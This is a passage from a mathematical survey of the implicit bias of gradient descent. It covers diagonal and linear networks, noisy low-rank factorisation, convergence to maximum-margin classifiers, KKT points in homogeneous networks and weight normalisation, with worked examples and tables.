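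A diagonal network would have converged to $(0, 2.5)$, although it represents the same linear predictors. The two architectures differ in their symmetry. Rotating the inputs of a fully connected network and its first layer together leaves training unchanged, so training does not favour the coordinate axes. A diagonal network ties its weights to those axes, so its training can favour a small $\ell_1$ norm, which depends on the choice of axes. Yun and colleagues extend this to a wider class of networks that act like diagonal ones after a fixed linear change of coordinates. From a suitable small initialisation, training these networks favours a small weighted $\ell_1$ norm in the new coordinates, so a designer can choose the basis in which the solution will be sparse.

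Unlike the diagonal network, the fully connected network can leave the kernel regime and still select the same fit as a linear model with fixed features. This happens at small initialisation, where the tangent kernel changes during training. Azulay and colleagues suggest calling this limit the "anti-NTK regime", after the neural tangent kernel. At large initialisation, the selected fit depends on where training starts. With one hidden unit and balanced layers, it is the fit nearest to $w_0$ when squared distance along the direction of $w_0$ is given half weight.

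### How much noise the low-rank phase tolerates

Real data rarely come from an exactly low-rank matrix. In *Stability of Low-Rank Implicit Regularization in Perturbed Deep Matrix Factorization*, Wang and Chou study the effect of adding a symmetric noise matrix $E$ to a positive semidefinite target, with all entries observed. They analyse gradient descent with finite step sizes and start every layer at the same multiple of the identity, so the layers are exactly balanced. The analysis does not cover missing entries or unbalanced initialisations.

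Under these conditions the low-rank tendency survives as a phase of training, but not as a property of the endpoint. Gradient descent eventually learns every positive eigenvalue of the noisy target, including those that the noise created. Before that, there can be a window of steps in which $W$ stays close to a matrix of low rank. Wang and Chou measure this closeness by the nuclear norm divided by the largest singular value, a different effective rank from the one Arora and colleagues use. Within the window, and for a suitably small start, noise adds at most

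$$\frac{2r\,\|E\|}{\lambda_1}$$

to the gap between the effective rank of $W$ and that of the best rank-$r$ approximation of the clean target. Here $\|E\|$ is the largest singular value of the noise and $\lambda_1$ the largest eigenvalue of the clean target. Their bound on the error in the matrix itself also grows in proportion to $\|E\|$, and it becomes weak when two eigenvalues of the target are close together.

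Noise also changes when the window ends. In their two-layer example, the leading eigenvalues are 10, 5 and 1, each layer starts at $0.01\,I$ and the step size is 0.005. By their formula, the rank-2 window ends at about step 700, or at about step 600 if noise raises the third eigenvalue from 1 to 1.2. Weak noise takes longer to appear in the solution. If the target has rank 3 and noise adds a fourth eigenvalue of 0.1, the rank-3 window lasts until about step 4,700, so stopping inside the window keeps most of the noise out.

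The window also requires a small step size. Without noise, Wang and Chou saw clear plateaus at ranks 1, 2 and 3 with a step size of 0.005, and none with a step size of 0.1.

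## What does training select when the loss is logistic and the data can be separated?

In regression, training can end at finite weights that fit the data exactly, but a classifier trained with the logistic loss has no such endpoint. Let each label $y_i$ be $1$ or $-1$, and let a linear model with weights $w$ predict the sign of $a_i \cdot w$. The signed output $m_i = y_i\, a_i \cdot w$ is positive when the prediction is correct, and the logistic loss is $\sum_i \log(1 + e^{-m_i})$.

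Suppose that the data are separable, meaning that some vector $w_*$ classifies every example correctly. At any $w$, the slope of the loss in the direction of $w_*$ is

$$-\sum_i \frac{y_i\, a_i \cdot w_*}{1 + e^{m_i}} .$$

Every term is negative, so the gradient is never zero at finite weights. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) concludes that gradient descent with a small enough step size drives the loss to zero, and the weights and all signed outputs to infinity.

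Doubling $w$ changes no prediction, so the classifier depends only on the direction $w/\|w\|$. Many directions usually separate the data. Soudry and colleagues prove that gradient descent converges to the direction of

$$\hat w = \arg\min_w \tfrac12\|w\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad m_i \ge 1 \ \text{ for all } i .$$

This is the direction of largest margin, because minimising the length of $w$ for a fixed smallest output gives the same direction as maximising the smallest output for a fixed length. A support vector machine (SVM) solves this problem explicitly.

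### Why the worst-classified examples decide

When the margins $m_i$ are large and positive, the logistic loss is close to the exponential loss $\sum_i e^{-m_i}$, whose negative gradient is $\sum_i e^{-m_i}\, y_i a_i$. Each example therefore enters the gradient with coefficient $e^{-m_i}$. If the weights grow along a fixed direction, an example whose margin grows twice as fast as the smallest margin has a coefficient equal to the square of the largest coefficient, so its contribution soon becomes negligible by comparison.

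In the long run only the examples with the smallest output, called support vectors, contribute, so the limiting direction is a sum of support vectors with non-negative coefficients. This property and the constraints together form the KKT conditions for the problem above. Because the problem is convex, a point that satisfies these conditions is optimal.

This argument assumes that the direction converges. The full theorem proves it, for any starting point:

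$$w(t) = \hat w \log t + \rho(t),$$

where the remainder $\rho(t)$ stays bounded for almost all datasets and grows at most like $\log\log t$ for the rest. The logarithm comes from a balance. If $w = \hat w \log t$, each support vector has output $\log t$ and pull $1/t$, which matches the speed at which $\log t$ grows. Dividing by $\|w(t)\|$ shows that the direction approaches its limit at a rate of order $1/\log t$, while the loss falls much faster, like $1/t$.

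### An example with two inputs

If the data are two examples with label 1 and inputs $(1,1)$ and $(3,0)$, the shortest $w$ that gives both an output of at least 1 is $(0.5, 0.5)$. The second example's output is then 1.5, so the first is the only support vector, and the direction of the trained weights should tend to that of $(1,1)$.

Gradient flow on the exponential loss from zero gives $w = s_1(1,1) + s_2(3,0)$, where $s_i$ is the accumulated pull of example $i$. The outputs are $m_1 = 2s_1 + 3s_2$ and $m_2 = 3s_1 + 9s_2$, so

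$$\frac{ds_2}{ds_1} = e^{m_1 - m_2} = e^{-s_1 - 6s_2}, \qquad s_2 = \tfrac16 \log\left(7 - 6e^{-s_1}\right).$$

While $s_1$ grows without limit, $s_2$ never exceeds 0.33. Over infinite training time, the second example adds less than 1 to the first weight.

| Time | Weights | Second weight divided by first (limit 1) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $(0.99, 0.43)$ | 0.43 | 0.29 |
| $10^2$ | $(3.14, 2.22)$ | 0.71 | 0.005 |
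| $10^4$ | $(5.44, 4.47)$ | 0.82 | $5 \times 10^{-5}$ |
| $10^8$ | $(10.04, 9.07)$ | 0.90 | $5 \times 10^{-9}$ |
| $10^{16}$ | $(19.25, 18.28)$ | 0.95 | $5 \times 10^{-17}$ |

Halving the remaining gap takes roughly the square of the time already spent.

The influence of the starting weights fades just as slowly. With the single input $(1,2)$, target 5 and a start at $(3,0)$, least squares ended at $(3.4, 0.8)$, so the start permanently affected the solution. With label 1 and the exponential loss, the direction tends to $(1,2)$ from every start. But when the loss has fallen to $10^{-7}$, weights that started at $(3,0)$ have only reached $(5.6, 5.2)$, which is still far from that direction.

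The slow rate helps explain why training a classifier after it reaches perfect training accuracy can still change it, and why its loss on held-out data can be misleading. If the limiting direction misclassifies a held-out example, the size of the wrong output grows like $\log t$, and so does the loss on that example. Soudry and colleagues saw the same pattern in a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, where the validation loss rose from 0.52 to 1.18 between epochs 50 and 4,000 while the validation error fell from 12.4% to 8.9%. The theorem does not cover this network, and most of the improvement came before epoch 400, when the training error was still above zero.

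The model can also make good predictions without getting close to the limit. Vardi cites a result by Shamir that gradient descent reaches a sufficiently large margin on most of the examples much earlier.

The theorem depends on the exponential tail of the loss. Soudry and colleagues report that losses with polynomial tails do not lead to the maximum margin, because a heavier tail lets well-classified examples continue to influence the solution.

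### Linear networks: the layers tend to rank one

For a fully connected linear network with one output, the product of the layers tends to the same maximum-margin direction as a one-layer model. *Gradient descent aligns the layers of deep linear networks* (Ji and Telgarsky, 2018) proves that each weight matrix, divided by its Frobenius norm, tends to a rank-one matrix, and that each layer's output direction aligns with the next layer's input direction.

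This happens because deep linear networks obey a conservation law that keeps $W_{j+1}^\top W_{j+1} - W_jW_j^\top$ constant. The last layer is a single row, so $W_N^\top W_N$ has rank one, and $W_{N-1}W_{N-1}^\top$ differs from it only by a constant matrix. The same reasoning applies to each earlier layer in turn. In every layer, the sum of the squared singular values other than the largest therefore stays below a bound fixed by the starting weights. The largest singular value grows to infinity, so the others become negligible in comparison. This growth under logistic loss eventually makes any initial imbalance irrelevant, whereas in regression the layers line up closely only if they start balanced or very small.

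The 2018 theorem requires training to start at a non-stationary point where the loss is no higher than the zero predictor's. Its maximum-margin result also assumes that the support vectors span the input space and excludes a negligible set of datasets. Ji and Telgarsky (2020), in *Directional convergence and alignment in deep learning*, removed these restrictions on the data. Their result applies when the starting point already classifies every example correctly and its total loss is below the loss of a single example with output zero.

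### Representation cost

Other linear architectures select different classifiers. Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Linear Convolutional Networks*, studied networks in which the coefficients $w$ are a homogeneous polynomial $P(\theta)$ of the trained weights $\theta$. They assumed that the loss tends to zero and that the weights and the gradient with respect to $w$ converge in direction. The weights then tend to the direction of a KKT point of

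$$\min_\theta \|\theta\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad y_i\, a_i \cdot P(\theta) \ge 1 \ \text{ for all } i .$$

To see what this means for the classifier, we can minimise in two stages: first find the cheapest weights for each $w$, then choose the best $w$. The first stage gives the representation cost from the earlier sections,

$$R(w) = \min\{\|\theta\|^2 : P(\theta) = w\},$$

and the second minimises $R(w)$ under the margin constraints.

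In a diagonal network with $L$ layers, each coefficient is a product of $L$ weights, $w_j = u_{1j}u_{2j}\cdots u_{Lj}$. The arithmetic mean of the squared weights is at least their geometric mean, so

$$u_{1j}^2 + \dots + u_{Lj}^2 \ \ge\ L\left(u_{1j}^2 \cdots u_{Lj}^2\right)^{1/L} = L\,|w_j|^{2/L},$$

with equality when all $L$ weights have the same size. Adding up the coefficients gives $R(w) = L\sum_j |w_j|^{2/L}$. Minimising it is the same as minimising the $2/L$ quasi-norm, which is the $\ell_1$ norm at depth 2.

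In a fully connected network, the same inequality applies to the Frobenius norms of whole layers. Their product is at least $\|w\|$, with equality when the layers are rank-one and aligned.

A convolutional layer slides one filter across the input. Gunasekar and colleagues consider circular convolutions with filters as wide as the input, followed by a fully connected output layer. The discrete Fourier transform turns these convolutions into multiplication at each frequency and preserves sums of squares. The network therefore acts as a diagonal network on the Fourier coefficients $\hat w_k$ of $w$.

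| Linear network with $L$ layers | Representation cost | What a low cost favours |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, one output | $L\,\lVert w\rVert^{2/L}$ | small Euclidean norm at every depth |
| Diagonal | $L\sum_j \lvert w_j\rvert^{2/L}$ | few nonzero coefficients |
| Convolutional, full-width filters | $L\sum_k \lvert\hat w_k\rvert^{2/L}$ | few nonzero frequencies |

For example, $(1,0,0,0)$ and $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12,\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$ have the same Euclidean norm. At depth 2, the smallest sum of squared weights that represents the first vector is 2 in a diagonal network and 4 in a convolutional one. For the second vector, the two values are swapped. Practical convolutional networks use much narrower filters, which changes these values.

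In a two-layer network with several outputs, the smallest sum of squared weights that can represent a matrix $W$ is twice the nuclear norm of $W$. Soudry and colleagues report a corresponding result for matrix factorisation with the exponential loss. Under additional convergence assumptions, it relates the limiting direction to the largest margin for a given nuclear norm, whatever the initialisation.

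### A low cost is not guaranteed

Diagonal networks trained with squared loss from tiny, equal initial weights approach the solution with the smallest $\ell_1$ norm at every depth. For logistic loss at depth $L \ge 3$, Gunasekar and colleagues prove only convergence to a first-order stationary point of the $2/L$ quasi-norm problem. That problem is not convex, so the stationary point need not minimise the quasi-norm.

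A classification version of the earlier example with three coefficients shows the difference. It has two data points with label 1 and inputs $(1, 0, 0.4)$ and $(0, 1, 0.4)$. As in the regression version, $(0,0,2.5)$ has the lowest penalty at depth 3, below that of $(1,1,0)$.

Now start every weight at $\alpha > 0$, so that the three weights behind coefficient $j$ keep a common value $u_j$. Gradient flow gives $\dot u_j = u_j^2\,p_j$, where $p_j$ is the pull on coefficient $j$. The two examples have equal outputs throughout, so $p_3 = 0.8\,p_1$. Dividing by $u_j^2$ and integrating gives

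$$\frac{1}{u_3} = \frac{0.2}{\alpha} + \frac{0.8}{u_1} .$$

As $u_1$ grows to infinity, $u_3$ rises only to $5\alpha$, so the direction of the coefficients tends to $(1,1,0)$ for every $\alpha$. This point is a local optimum of the margin problem, but its objective value is about 9% above the minimum. If the weights that produce the third coefficient start more than 1.25 times as large as the others, the direction tends to $(0,0,1)$ instead. The relative sizes of the starting weights can therefore determine which of two stationary points the flow approaches, even with infinite training.

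### The theorem for homogeneous networks

The weight-space result extends to nonlinear networks. Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, consider any network $f(\theta; a)$ that is homogeneous of order $L$ in its weights, including ReLU networks without bias terms. For gradient flow they also require three things:

- the output must be regular enough for the chain rule to hold along the path, which is true of almost all networks in use;
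- the loss must have an exponential tail, as the logistic and cross-entropy losses do;
- at some time, the total loss must fall below the loss of a single example with output zero, which is 1 for the exponential loss and $\log 2$ for the logistic loss.

The last condition ensures that every training example is on the correct side. The theorem does not show that training reaches this point. From then on, the loss tends to zero, the weights grow to infinity, and every limit of the direction $\theta/\|\theta\|$ is the direction of a KKT point of

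$$\min_\theta \tfrac12\|\theta\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad y_i f(\theta; a_i) \ge 1 \ \text{ for all } i .$$

The proof follows a smoothed version of the margin, $\tilde\gamma = \log(1/\ell)/\rho^L$, where $\ell$ is the total exponential loss and $\rho = \|\theta\|$. Moving $\theta$ along its own direction scales all outputs together and leaves the margin unchanged. Moving it sideways lowers the loss without lengthening $\theta$, which raises the margin. With $\hat\theta = \theta/\rho$, Lyu and Li make this precise:

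$$\frac{d\log\tilde\gamma}{d\log\rho} \ \ge\ L\left\|\frac{d\hat\theta}{d\log\rho}\right\|^2 .$$

The margin is bounded but $\log\rho$ grows to infinity, so at some moments the direction must hardly change per unit of $\log\rho$. At those moments the gradient is nearly parallel to $\theta$ and comes mostly from the examples with the smallest outputs. These two properties are approximately the KKT conditions.

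This argument does not prove that the direction converges. Lyu and Li give a smooth homogeneous function for which the direction circles forever. Ji and Telgarsky proved in 2020 that the direction does converge if the network is "definable", a condition that rules out endless oscillation and holds for the usual layers, including ReLU and max-pooling.

For gradient descent with finite steps, Lyu and Li assume that the network's outputs are twice continuously differentiable in the weights, which excludes ReLU networks. Later papers prove KKT theorems for other training methods, which favour other margins. *Flavors of Margin* (2024) covers steepest descent in general norms, *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026) covers Adam and Muon, and *Implicit Bias of Mirror Flow in Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026) covers some mirror flows.

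The norm of the weights grows like $(\log t)^{1/L}$, where $L$ is the order, so it grows even more slowly in deeper networks. Lyu and Li trained a convolutional network on handwritten digits for about 10,000 epochs and reached a normalised margin of about 0.00018 with a constant step size. When they enlarged the step size as the loss fell, the margin reached about 0.0012 and the loss fell below $10^{-800}$.

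### What a KKT point guarantees

The KKT conditions state that

$$\theta = \sum_i \lambda_i\, y_i \nabla f(\theta; a_i), \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0,$$

where $\lambda_i$ is zero unless example $i$ has signed output exactly 1. Lyu and Li draw a consequence from this. If we freeze the features $\nabla f$ at the limiting direction, the network is the maximum-margin classifier for those features. An SVM with the tangent kernel of the trained network would therefore select the same classifier. The condition does not determine whether training found good features.

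In linear classification and in fully connected linear networks, the limit has the largest possible margin. But Vardi notes that in general a KKT point need not even be a local optimum, and Vardi, Shamir and Srebro proved that gradient flow can end at such points in simple networks.

Suppose a two-layer ReLU network has two hidden units and is trained on two examples with label 1 and inputs $(3,1)$ and $(-3,1)$. The first unit starts with input weights $(0,1)$ and the second with $(0,-1)$, both with output weight 1. The second unit outputs zero on both examples, so its gradient is zero and its weights never change. The first unit classifies both examples correctly and grows without limit along $(0,1)$, so the second unit's share of the weights is zero in the limiting direction.

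After scaling to output 1, the first unit has input weights $(0,1)$ and output weight 1, so the sum of squared weights is 2. Giving each example its own unit, aligned with that example's input, would reduce the sum to 1.26. Arbitrarily small changes to the weights can also reduce it. Giving the second unit an output weight of $\epsilon$ and input weights of length $\epsilon$ along $(3,1)$ adds $2\epsilon^2$ to the sum, but it raises the first example's output by $3.16\epsilon^2$, so the first unit's squared weights can fall by about $3.16\epsilon^2$. The limit is therefore not a local optimum, although it is a KKT point. Small changes to the initialisation would not help, because the second unit would still be inactive on both examples.

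The KKT equation also implies, testably, that the final weights are a weighted sum of gradients at training examples. Haim and colleagues used only the trained weights to search for inputs $a_i$ and multipliers $\lambda_i$ that satisfy the equation, and recovered recognisable training images from some small classifiers. This suggests that training for a finite time can come close enough to the KKT conditions for the equation to be informative. It does not show that the margin was large, since poor KKT points satisfy the same equation. The method can recover only examples with a positive multiplier, which lie on the margin.

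### Stopping at a finite loss

With squared loss, a diagonal network trains in the kernel regime if its initialisation is large and in the rich regime if it is small. With a loss that has an exponential tail, such as the logistic loss, the limiting bias is that of the rich regime at any initialisation scale. *Implicit Bias in Deep Linear Classification* (2020) reconciles this result with the kernel regime by accounting for how far training has lowered the loss.

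The two-layer diagonal network shows the effect exactly. Its coefficients were $x_j = 2\alpha^2\sinh(4s_j)$, with $s$ in the span of the inputs, and this formula holds for any differentiable loss. For the single input $(1,2)$ with label 1, $s = (\nu, 2\nu)$ for some growing $\nu$, so

$$\frac{x_2}{x_1} = 2\cosh(4\nu), \qquad x_1 + 2x_2 = \log\frac1\ell .$$

The ratio starts at 2, which corresponds to the direction of largest Euclidean margin, and tends to infinity, which corresponds to the direction $(0,1)$ that an $\ell_1$ bias selects. Dividing the second equation by $\alpha^2$ shows that the direction depends only on $\log(1/\ell)/\alpha^2$.

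| $\alpha^2$ | $x_2/x_1$ at loss $10^{-2}$ | at loss $10^{-10}$ | at loss $10^{-100}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.00 | 2.05 | 3.50 |
| 1 | 2.18 | 3.50 | 10.6 |
| 0.01 | 15.0 | 33.7 | 107 |

At $\alpha^2 = 10$, the network still behaves almost like a model with fixed features when the loss is $10^{-10}$. Reaching a ratio of 20 would require a loss of about $10^{-3500}$. The initialisation scale can therefore matter more for a network trained to an ordinary loss than the infinite-time theorem implies.

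### Networks that are not homogeneous

Bias terms and residual connections break homogeneity, but early experiments suggested that the conclusions might still hold. Ji and Telgarsky found that the normalised outputs on CIFAR-10 also settled in DenseNet, which has both, and Lyu and Li saw the margin rise in a convolutional network with biases.

Cai, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Deep Networks*, prove a version of the theorem for networks that are nearly homogeneous. A homogeneous network of order $M$ satisfies $\theta \cdot \nabla f = M f$. Cai and colleagues allow an error in this equation that grows at most like $\|\theta\|^{M-1}$, one order below the output, and put similar bounds on the size of the output and its gradient. Such a network approaches a homogeneous one as its weights grow:

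$$f_{\mathsf H}(\theta; a) = \lim_{r\to\infty} \frac{f(r\theta; a)}{r^M} .$$

For instance, the one-dimensional residual network $f = v(a + ua)$ is the sum of $va$, of order 1, and $uva$, of order 2. Its homogeneous limit is $uva$, so the skip connection's term drops out.

The loss must also become small enough that every example's signed output exceeds the largest possible difference between $f$ and $f_{\mathsf H}$. From then on, a corrected margin rises, the weights diverge and their direction converges. If the network is smooth in its weights, the limit is a KKT point of the margin problem for $f_{\mathsf H}$. The same results hold for gradient descent with any fixed step size, under additional smoothness conditions and once the loss is small relative to the inverse of the step size.

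The definition covers standard residual networks without batch normalisation, though the KKT result excludes ReLU networks because it requires smoothness. The lower-order terms also fade very slowly. The bound on the relative gap between the corrected and the true margin shrinks like $(\log t)^{-1/M}$. For an 18-layer residual network, where $M = 18$, this factor is still 0.74 at $t = 10^{100}$.

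Normalisation layers and the softmax function fall outside the definition because their outputs stay bounded however large the weights become. This also excludes networks with softmax attention.

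## What does weight normalisation select?

Weight normalisation trains the length and the direction of a weight vector separately. Salimans and Kingma proposed it in 2016 as a substitute for batch normalisation, which rescales a network's internal signals using statistics of the current batch. It writes the weights as

$$x = g\,\frac{v}{\|v\|},$$

where the number $g$ sets the length and the vector $v$ sets the direction. Gradient descent updates $g$ and $v$ instead of $x$. A linear model written this way still represents the same predictors, but training it from the same starting point can end at a different fit.

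### Only the direction of v matters

Doubling $v$ leaves $x$ unchanged, so the loss does not change along the line through the origin and $v$. The gradient with respect to $v$ is therefore perpendicular to $v$. Under gradient flow this gives

$$\frac{d}{dt}\|v\|^2 = -2\,v\cdot\nabla_v L = 0,$$

so $\|v\|$ is a conserved quantity. A finite step along a perpendicular direction always makes the vector longer, since by Pythagoras' theorem

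$$\|v_{t+1}\|^2 = \|v_t\|^2 + \eta^2\|\nabla_v L\|^2 .$$

In the running example $x_1 + 2x_2 = 5$, starting at $(3,0)$ with $g = 3$ and $v = (1,0)$ gives a gradient of $(0,-12)$ with respect to $v$. A step of size 0.01 moves $v$ to $(1, 0.12)$, which has length 1.007. A step of size 0.1 moves it to $(1, 1.2)$, which has length 1.56.

As $v$ grows, its direction changes more slowly. The gradient with respect to $v$ is proportional to $1/\|v\|$, and a given displacement turns a longer vector through a smaller angle. For small steps, the angle turned per step is therefore proportional to $\eta/\|v\|^2$. After the step of size 0.1, $\|v\|^2$ is 2.44, so the same gradient with respect to $x$ turns the weights 2.44 times more slowly.

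### What changes in least squares

On least squares, ordinary gradient descent never changes the part of $x$ perpendicular to all the inputs. *Implicit Regularization and Convergence for Weight Normalization* (Wu, Dobriban and colleagues, 2019) shows that weight normalisation can shrink this part.

Let $\|v\| = 1$ at the start, and let the step size for $g$ be $c$ times the step size for $v$. In the limit of small steps,

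$$\dot g = -c\,v\cdot\nabla L, \qquad \dot v = -g\left(\nabla L - (v\cdot\nabla L)\,v\right),$$

where $\nabla L$ is the gradient with respect to $x$. Write $v^\perp$ for the part of $v$ perpendicular to all inputs. Since $\nabla L$ lies in the span of the inputs, it contributes nothing to $v^\perp$ directly, and only the last term remains:

$$\dot v^\perp = g\,(v\cdot\nabla L)\,v^\perp = -\frac{g\,\dot g}{c}\,v^\perp .$$

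Integrating shows that $v^\perp e^{g^2/2c}$ stays constant. As the weights get longer, the perpendicular part of their direction shrinks exponentially in $g^2$.

Let $x^*$ be the fit with the smallest Euclidean norm, $x_0^\perp$ the perpendicular part of the starting weights, and $g_0$ and $g_\infty$ the initial and final lengths. If training fits the data, it ends at

$$x_\infty = x^* + \gamma\,x_0^\perp, \qquad \gamma = \frac{g_\infty}{g_0}\exp\left(\frac{g_0^2 - g_\infty^2}{2c}\right).$$

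Ordinary gradient descent corresponds to $\gamma = 1$. Wu and colleagues replace $g_\infty$ with $\|x^*\|$, which is accurate when the endpoint is close to $x^*$. *Optimization by Reparametrization* gives the exact form, which is an equation to solve for $x_\infty$ because $g_\infty$ is the length of $x_\infty$. Solving it for the running example, where $x^* = (1,2)$, gives these endpoints.

| Start | Ordinary descent | Weight normalisation, $c = 1$ | Weight normalisation, $c = 0.1$ |
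|---|---|---|---|
| $(0.01, 0)$ | $(1.01, 2.00)$ | $(1.15, 1.93)$ | $(1.00, 2.00)$ |
| $(1, 0)$ | $(1.80, 1.60)$ | $(1.24, 1.88)$ | $(1.00, 2.00)$ |
| $(3, 0)$ | $(3.40, 0.80)$ | $(2.90, 1.05)$ | $(2.80, 1.10)$ |

Starting from $(1,0)$, weight normalisation ends much nearer to $(1,2)$, and lowering $c$ removes almost all of the remaining distance. When $c$ is small, the direction has time to turn before the length has adjusted.

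From $(3,0)$ the improvement is modest for any $c$, because the starting vector is already longer than $x^*$. When $c$ is tiny, the weights turn at nearly constant length until they fit the data at about $(2.79, 1.11)$, which has length 3, and training stops there. If the starting vector is shorter than $x^*$, no fit of that length exists, so the direction keeps turning until it lies in the span of the inputs. These results therefore hold "far from zero" only up to about the length of the smallest fit.

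In the first row, where the start is close to zero, weight normalisation with $c = 1$ ends farther from $(1,2)$ than ordinary descent does. The function $g\,e^{-g^2/2c}$ rises until $g = \sqrt c$ and then falls, so lengthening the weights reliably reduces $\gamma$ only when $g_0$ is at least $\sqrt c$.

### Why a tiny start is not enough

*Optimization by Reparametrization* explains this with a mirror flow that runs at a varying speed, as in the balanced two-layer linear network. The selected fit minimises

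$$f(\|x\|) - f'(\|x_0\|)\,\frac{x_0\cdot x}{\|x_0\|}, \qquad f'(s) = e^{s^2/2c},$$

among all fits. The second term favours fits that point in the same direction as the start. In ordinary least squares, the corresponding term is $x_0\cdot x$, which vanishes as the start shrinks. Here $f'(0) = 1$, so the term survives and depends only on the starting direction. With $c = 1$ and a start along $(1,0)$, the endpoint stays near $(1.15, 1.93)$ however short the starting vector is.

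The choice of function for the length matters too. Exponential weight normalisation writes $x = e^{\beta}v/\|v\|$ and trains $\beta$. If $\|v\| = 1$ and both step sizes are equal, gradient flow becomes

$$\dot x = -\|x\|^2\,\nabla L .$$

This is ordinary gradient flow at a varying speed, so on least squares it selects the same fit as ordinary flow. Separating length from direction therefore does not by itself reduce the influence of the starting point. The standard version does reduce it, because the speed at which the length responds to the gradient does not grow with the length.

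Adding a linear layer need not change which solution is selected. Suppose $v$ is itself a product $Ww$ of a matrix and a vector, and that at the start the layers are balanced and the product has unit length. *Optimization by Reparametrization* then derives the same function $f$ as without the extra layer, provided the length is parametrised the same way.

### Convergence and finite steps

The new parameterisation makes the problem non-convex and adds stationary points at $g = 0$ that do not fit the data. Wu and colleagues show that gradient flow avoids these points if it starts with a lower loss than the zero predictor, because the loss never increases. *Optimization by Reparametrization* proves under the same starting condition that the weights converge for differentiable convex losses with a finite minimiser and a locally Lipschitz gradient. Its proofs cover only gradient flow.

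A small $c$ slows training. Wu and colleagues prove a bound in which the loss falls at a rate proportional to the smaller of $g^2$ and $c$, so dividing $c$ by ten can make the training time needed to guarantee a given loss ten times longer.

For finite steps, Wu and colleagues analyse a related algorithm that rescales $v$ to unit length after every update. It has the same small-step limit, and in their experiment with step size 0.005 the two algorithms gave overlapping curves. A gradient step leaves $v^\perp$ unchanged but can make $v$ longer, in which case the rescaling shrinks $v^\perp$.

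If the inputs are orthonormal and $0 < g_0 < \|x^*\|$, a two-stage schedule can bring this algorithm as close as desired to $x^*$. In the first stage, $g$ stays fixed or changes very slowly while the direction turns. In the second, $g$ grows to its final value. The number of steps grows logarithmically with the required accuracy.

For general inputs the guarantee is much more restrictive. Scale the data so that the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of inner products between inputs is 1, and let $\lambda$ be the smallest eigenvalue. Wu and colleagues fix $g$ at some $g_0 \le \lambda\|x^*\|/(2+\delta)$, with $\delta > 0$, and prove that $v^\perp$ then shrinks by a factor of at least $1 + \delta$ per step. Ordinary descent can then finish the training. With $\lambda = 0.01$, the starting length $g_0$ must be below half a percent of $\|x^*\|$, which is close to zero.

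In standard weight normalisation, multiplying $v$ by a factor $a$ has the same effect on $x$ as dividing the step size for $v$ by $a^2$, so the effective ratio of step sizes is $c\|v\|^2$. When steps are finite, large ones lengthen $v$ and raise this ratio. By the formula for the flow, this generally weakens the pull towards $x^*$.

### Sparse fits from larger initial weights

A plain diagonal network needs a small initialisation to select a sparse fit. Chou, Rauhut and Ward (2024) show in *Robust Implicit Regularization via Weight Normalization* that weight normalisation relaxes this requirement. They write each coefficient as $x_j = w_j^L$ with $L \ge 2$, and normalise the whole weight vector as $w = g\,v/\|v\|$.

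Their proof compares two invariants. Consider the changes to the coefficients that leave all predictions on the training set unchanged, and let $P$ be the projection onto this set of changes. At depth 2,

- ordinary gradient flow preserves $P(\log w_1, \dots, \log w_d)$;
- with weight normalisation and $\|v\| = 1$, gradient flow preserves $P(\log v_1 + g^2/2c, \dots, \log v_d + g^2/2c)$.

Substituting $w = gv$ into the second expression shows that the normalised network ends where an ordinary one would if its starting weights were multiplied by $\gamma$, the same factor as in least squares. For $L > 2$, the invariants contain the powers $w_j^{2-L}$ and $v_j^{2-L}$ instead of logarithms, but $\gamma$ is the same. This factor shrinks an unwanted part of the solution in least squares, whereas in a diagonal network it shrinks the effective initialisation, which moves the endpoint towards the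 fit with the smallest $\ell_1$ norm.

The theorem has several conditions:

- all starting weights are positive and a fit with non-negative coefficients exists;
- the starting length satisfies $\sqrt c \le g_0 \le \|x^*\|^{1/L}$, where $x^*$ is again the fit with the smallest Euclidean norm;
- some change that increases every coefficient leaves all predictions on the training set unchanged;
- the coefficients converge, which Chou and colleagues prove at depth 2 but assume for $L > 2$.

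Under these conditions $\gamma$ is at most 1. The third condition, which keeps the weights away from zero during training, fails for any example whose input entries are all positive, including $(1,2)$. But for that input the invariant keeps both weights positive, so we can still calculate the endpoint.

When both coefficients start at 1 and $L = 2$, ordinary flow ends at $(1.35, 1.82)$. Weight normalisation ends at $(1.04, 1.98)$ with $c = 1$ and at $(0.11, 2.44)$ with $c = 0.1$, close to the sparse fit $(0, 2.5)$. An ordinary network would have to start with both coefficients near 0.005 to reach $(0.11, 2.44)$.

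Chou and colleagues tested the method on 150 random measurements of a vector with 1,000 non-negative coefficients, ten of them nonzero and summing to 10. They used small constant steps and averaged each result over ten random instances. With $c = 0.1$ and starting coefficients that summed to 0.1, the reconstruction error of ordinary descent was 173,810 times that of weight normalisation at depth 2, and 92,164 times at depth 3.

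The formula for $\gamma$ accounts for such large ratios. At depth 2, $g^2$ is the sum of the coefficients. If this sum rises from 1 to 10 with $c = 0.1$, the effective starting coefficients are multiplied by $10\,e^{-90}$, or about $10^{-38}$. A starting sum of 1 corresponds to weights of about 0.03 each, the scale of the entries in a random unit vector. Chou and colleagues take this scale as representative of practice.

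In their experiments, the error generally fell as $c$ decreased, but at $c = 10$, which violates the condition on $g_0$, weight normalisation did no better than ordinary descent. They also warn that a very small $c$ makes training numerically unstable. When the true coefficients had both signs, they used a difference of two powers, as in the diagonal networks discussed earlier. Weight normalisation still helped in this case, but less, and their proof does not cover it.

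### Classification: standard and exponential versions

With logistic loss, the weights grow without bound, so any fixed contribution from the initial weights eventually becomes negligible, even without normalisation. Normalisation can still change how the weights are distributed among a network's units. Morwani and Ramaswamy (2020), in *Inductive Bias of Gradient Descent for Weight Normalized Smooth Homogeneous Neural Nets*, compare standard and exponential weight normalisation with a separate length and direction for each unit.

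Let $w_u$ be the incoming weights of unit $u$, and let $p_u$ be the size of the loss gradient with respect to them. Once the weights point directly against the gradient, the two versions obey

$$\frac{d\|w_u\|}{dt} = p_u \ \text{ (standard)}, \qquad \frac{d\|w_u\|}{dt} = \|w_u\|^2\,p_u \ \text{ (exponential)}.$$

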